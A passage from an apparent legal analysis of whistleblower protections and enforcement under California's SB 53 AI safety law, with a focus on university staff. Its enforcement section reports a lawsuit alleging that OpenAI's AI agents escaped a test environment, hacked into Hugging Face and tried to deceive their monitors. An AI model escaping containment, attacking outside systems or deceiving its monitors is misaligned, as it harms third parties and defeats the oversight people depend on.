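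Two older California laws protect university employees. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code is the state's general whistleblower law, and the California Whistleblower Protection Act covers state employees, including those of both university systems.

| | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Safety staff of a frontier developer | Private and public employees | State and state university employees |
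| Reports of a danger that breaks no law | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | Generally no | Yes, if it significantly threatens health or safety |
| Anonymous reports | Large developers must accept them | No special channel | The State Auditor accepts them |
| Going to court | The employee can sue directly | The employee can sue | The employee must first complain to the university |

The Whistleblower Protection Act fills much of the gap that SB 53 would leave. A Berkeley engineer who warned that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have some protection even if the training run was legal. The Act also covers engineers whose jobs don't involve safety, whom SB 53's rules leave out.

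The main weakness of the California Whistleblower Protection Act is its internal complaint procedure. In *Miklosy v. Regents of the University of California* (2008), two computer scientists at Lawrence Livermore, which the university then ran, claimed that it had retaliated against them for reporting problems with a nuclear weapons project. The California Supreme Court held that they could not sue for damages under the Act because the university had investigated their complaints on time and rejected them. The legislature changed the law in 2010, so an employee can now sue if the university has not dealt with a complaint satisfactorily within 18 months. The university could still release an AI model long before an employee who had warned about it could sue for retaliation.

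Federal law also protects employees of organizations with federal grants if they report a substantial danger to public health or safety related to the grant, but state immunity can block their complaints. In *Texas Education Agency v. U.S. Department of Education* (2021), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a Texas agency was immune from such a complaint. After *Galette*, an incorporated university would find it harder to use the same defence.

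New York's AI law has no whistleblower rules, so employees of SUNY and Cornell depend on general laws. The state's Civil Service Law protects public employees who report dangerous violations or improper government action to a government body. A separate labour law protects private employees who report a serious public danger, even if the danger violates no law. Illinois protects employees of frontier developers, which probably excludes staff of its state universities, but the state's ethics law for public employees protects them.

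### How California has enforced SB 53 so far

No lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 appears to have been reported by mid-November 2026, more than ten months after the law took effect. California brought a major AI safety case that month, but apparently under other laws.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. His office said in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI had "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without enough safeguards. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation by giving thin answers to subpoenas.

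The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the second claim falls under the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither article mentions SB 53. The complaint might still cite it, because the Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws.

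OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. The company said it had published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta may have had practical reasons to use the older laws. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, but SB 53 provides only for the civil penalty.

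The attack may also not have been a critical safety incident. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so OpenAI's loss of control over its models would not be enough to make it one. The complaint alleges that the models tried to deceive their monitors, but the state would have to prove that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk, which would be harder than proving a public nuisance.

Bonta could not easily bring the same case against the University of California. In the California Medical Association case, a Court of Appeal held that the Unfair Competition Law does not apply to the university. Public nuisance is a better option, since California courts have allowed nuisance claims against public bodies. If the university's AI agents escaped a test and attacked other computers, the attorney general could ask a court to stop the dangerous work without proving that the university was a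 "person" under SB 53. But the danger would have to be serious enough to count as a nuisance, so he could not use this claim over a missing transparency report.

The first official figures on SB 53 are due from 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin reporting each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general on whistleblower complaints. Both reports must be anonymized, so they may not show whether any incident or complaint involved a university.
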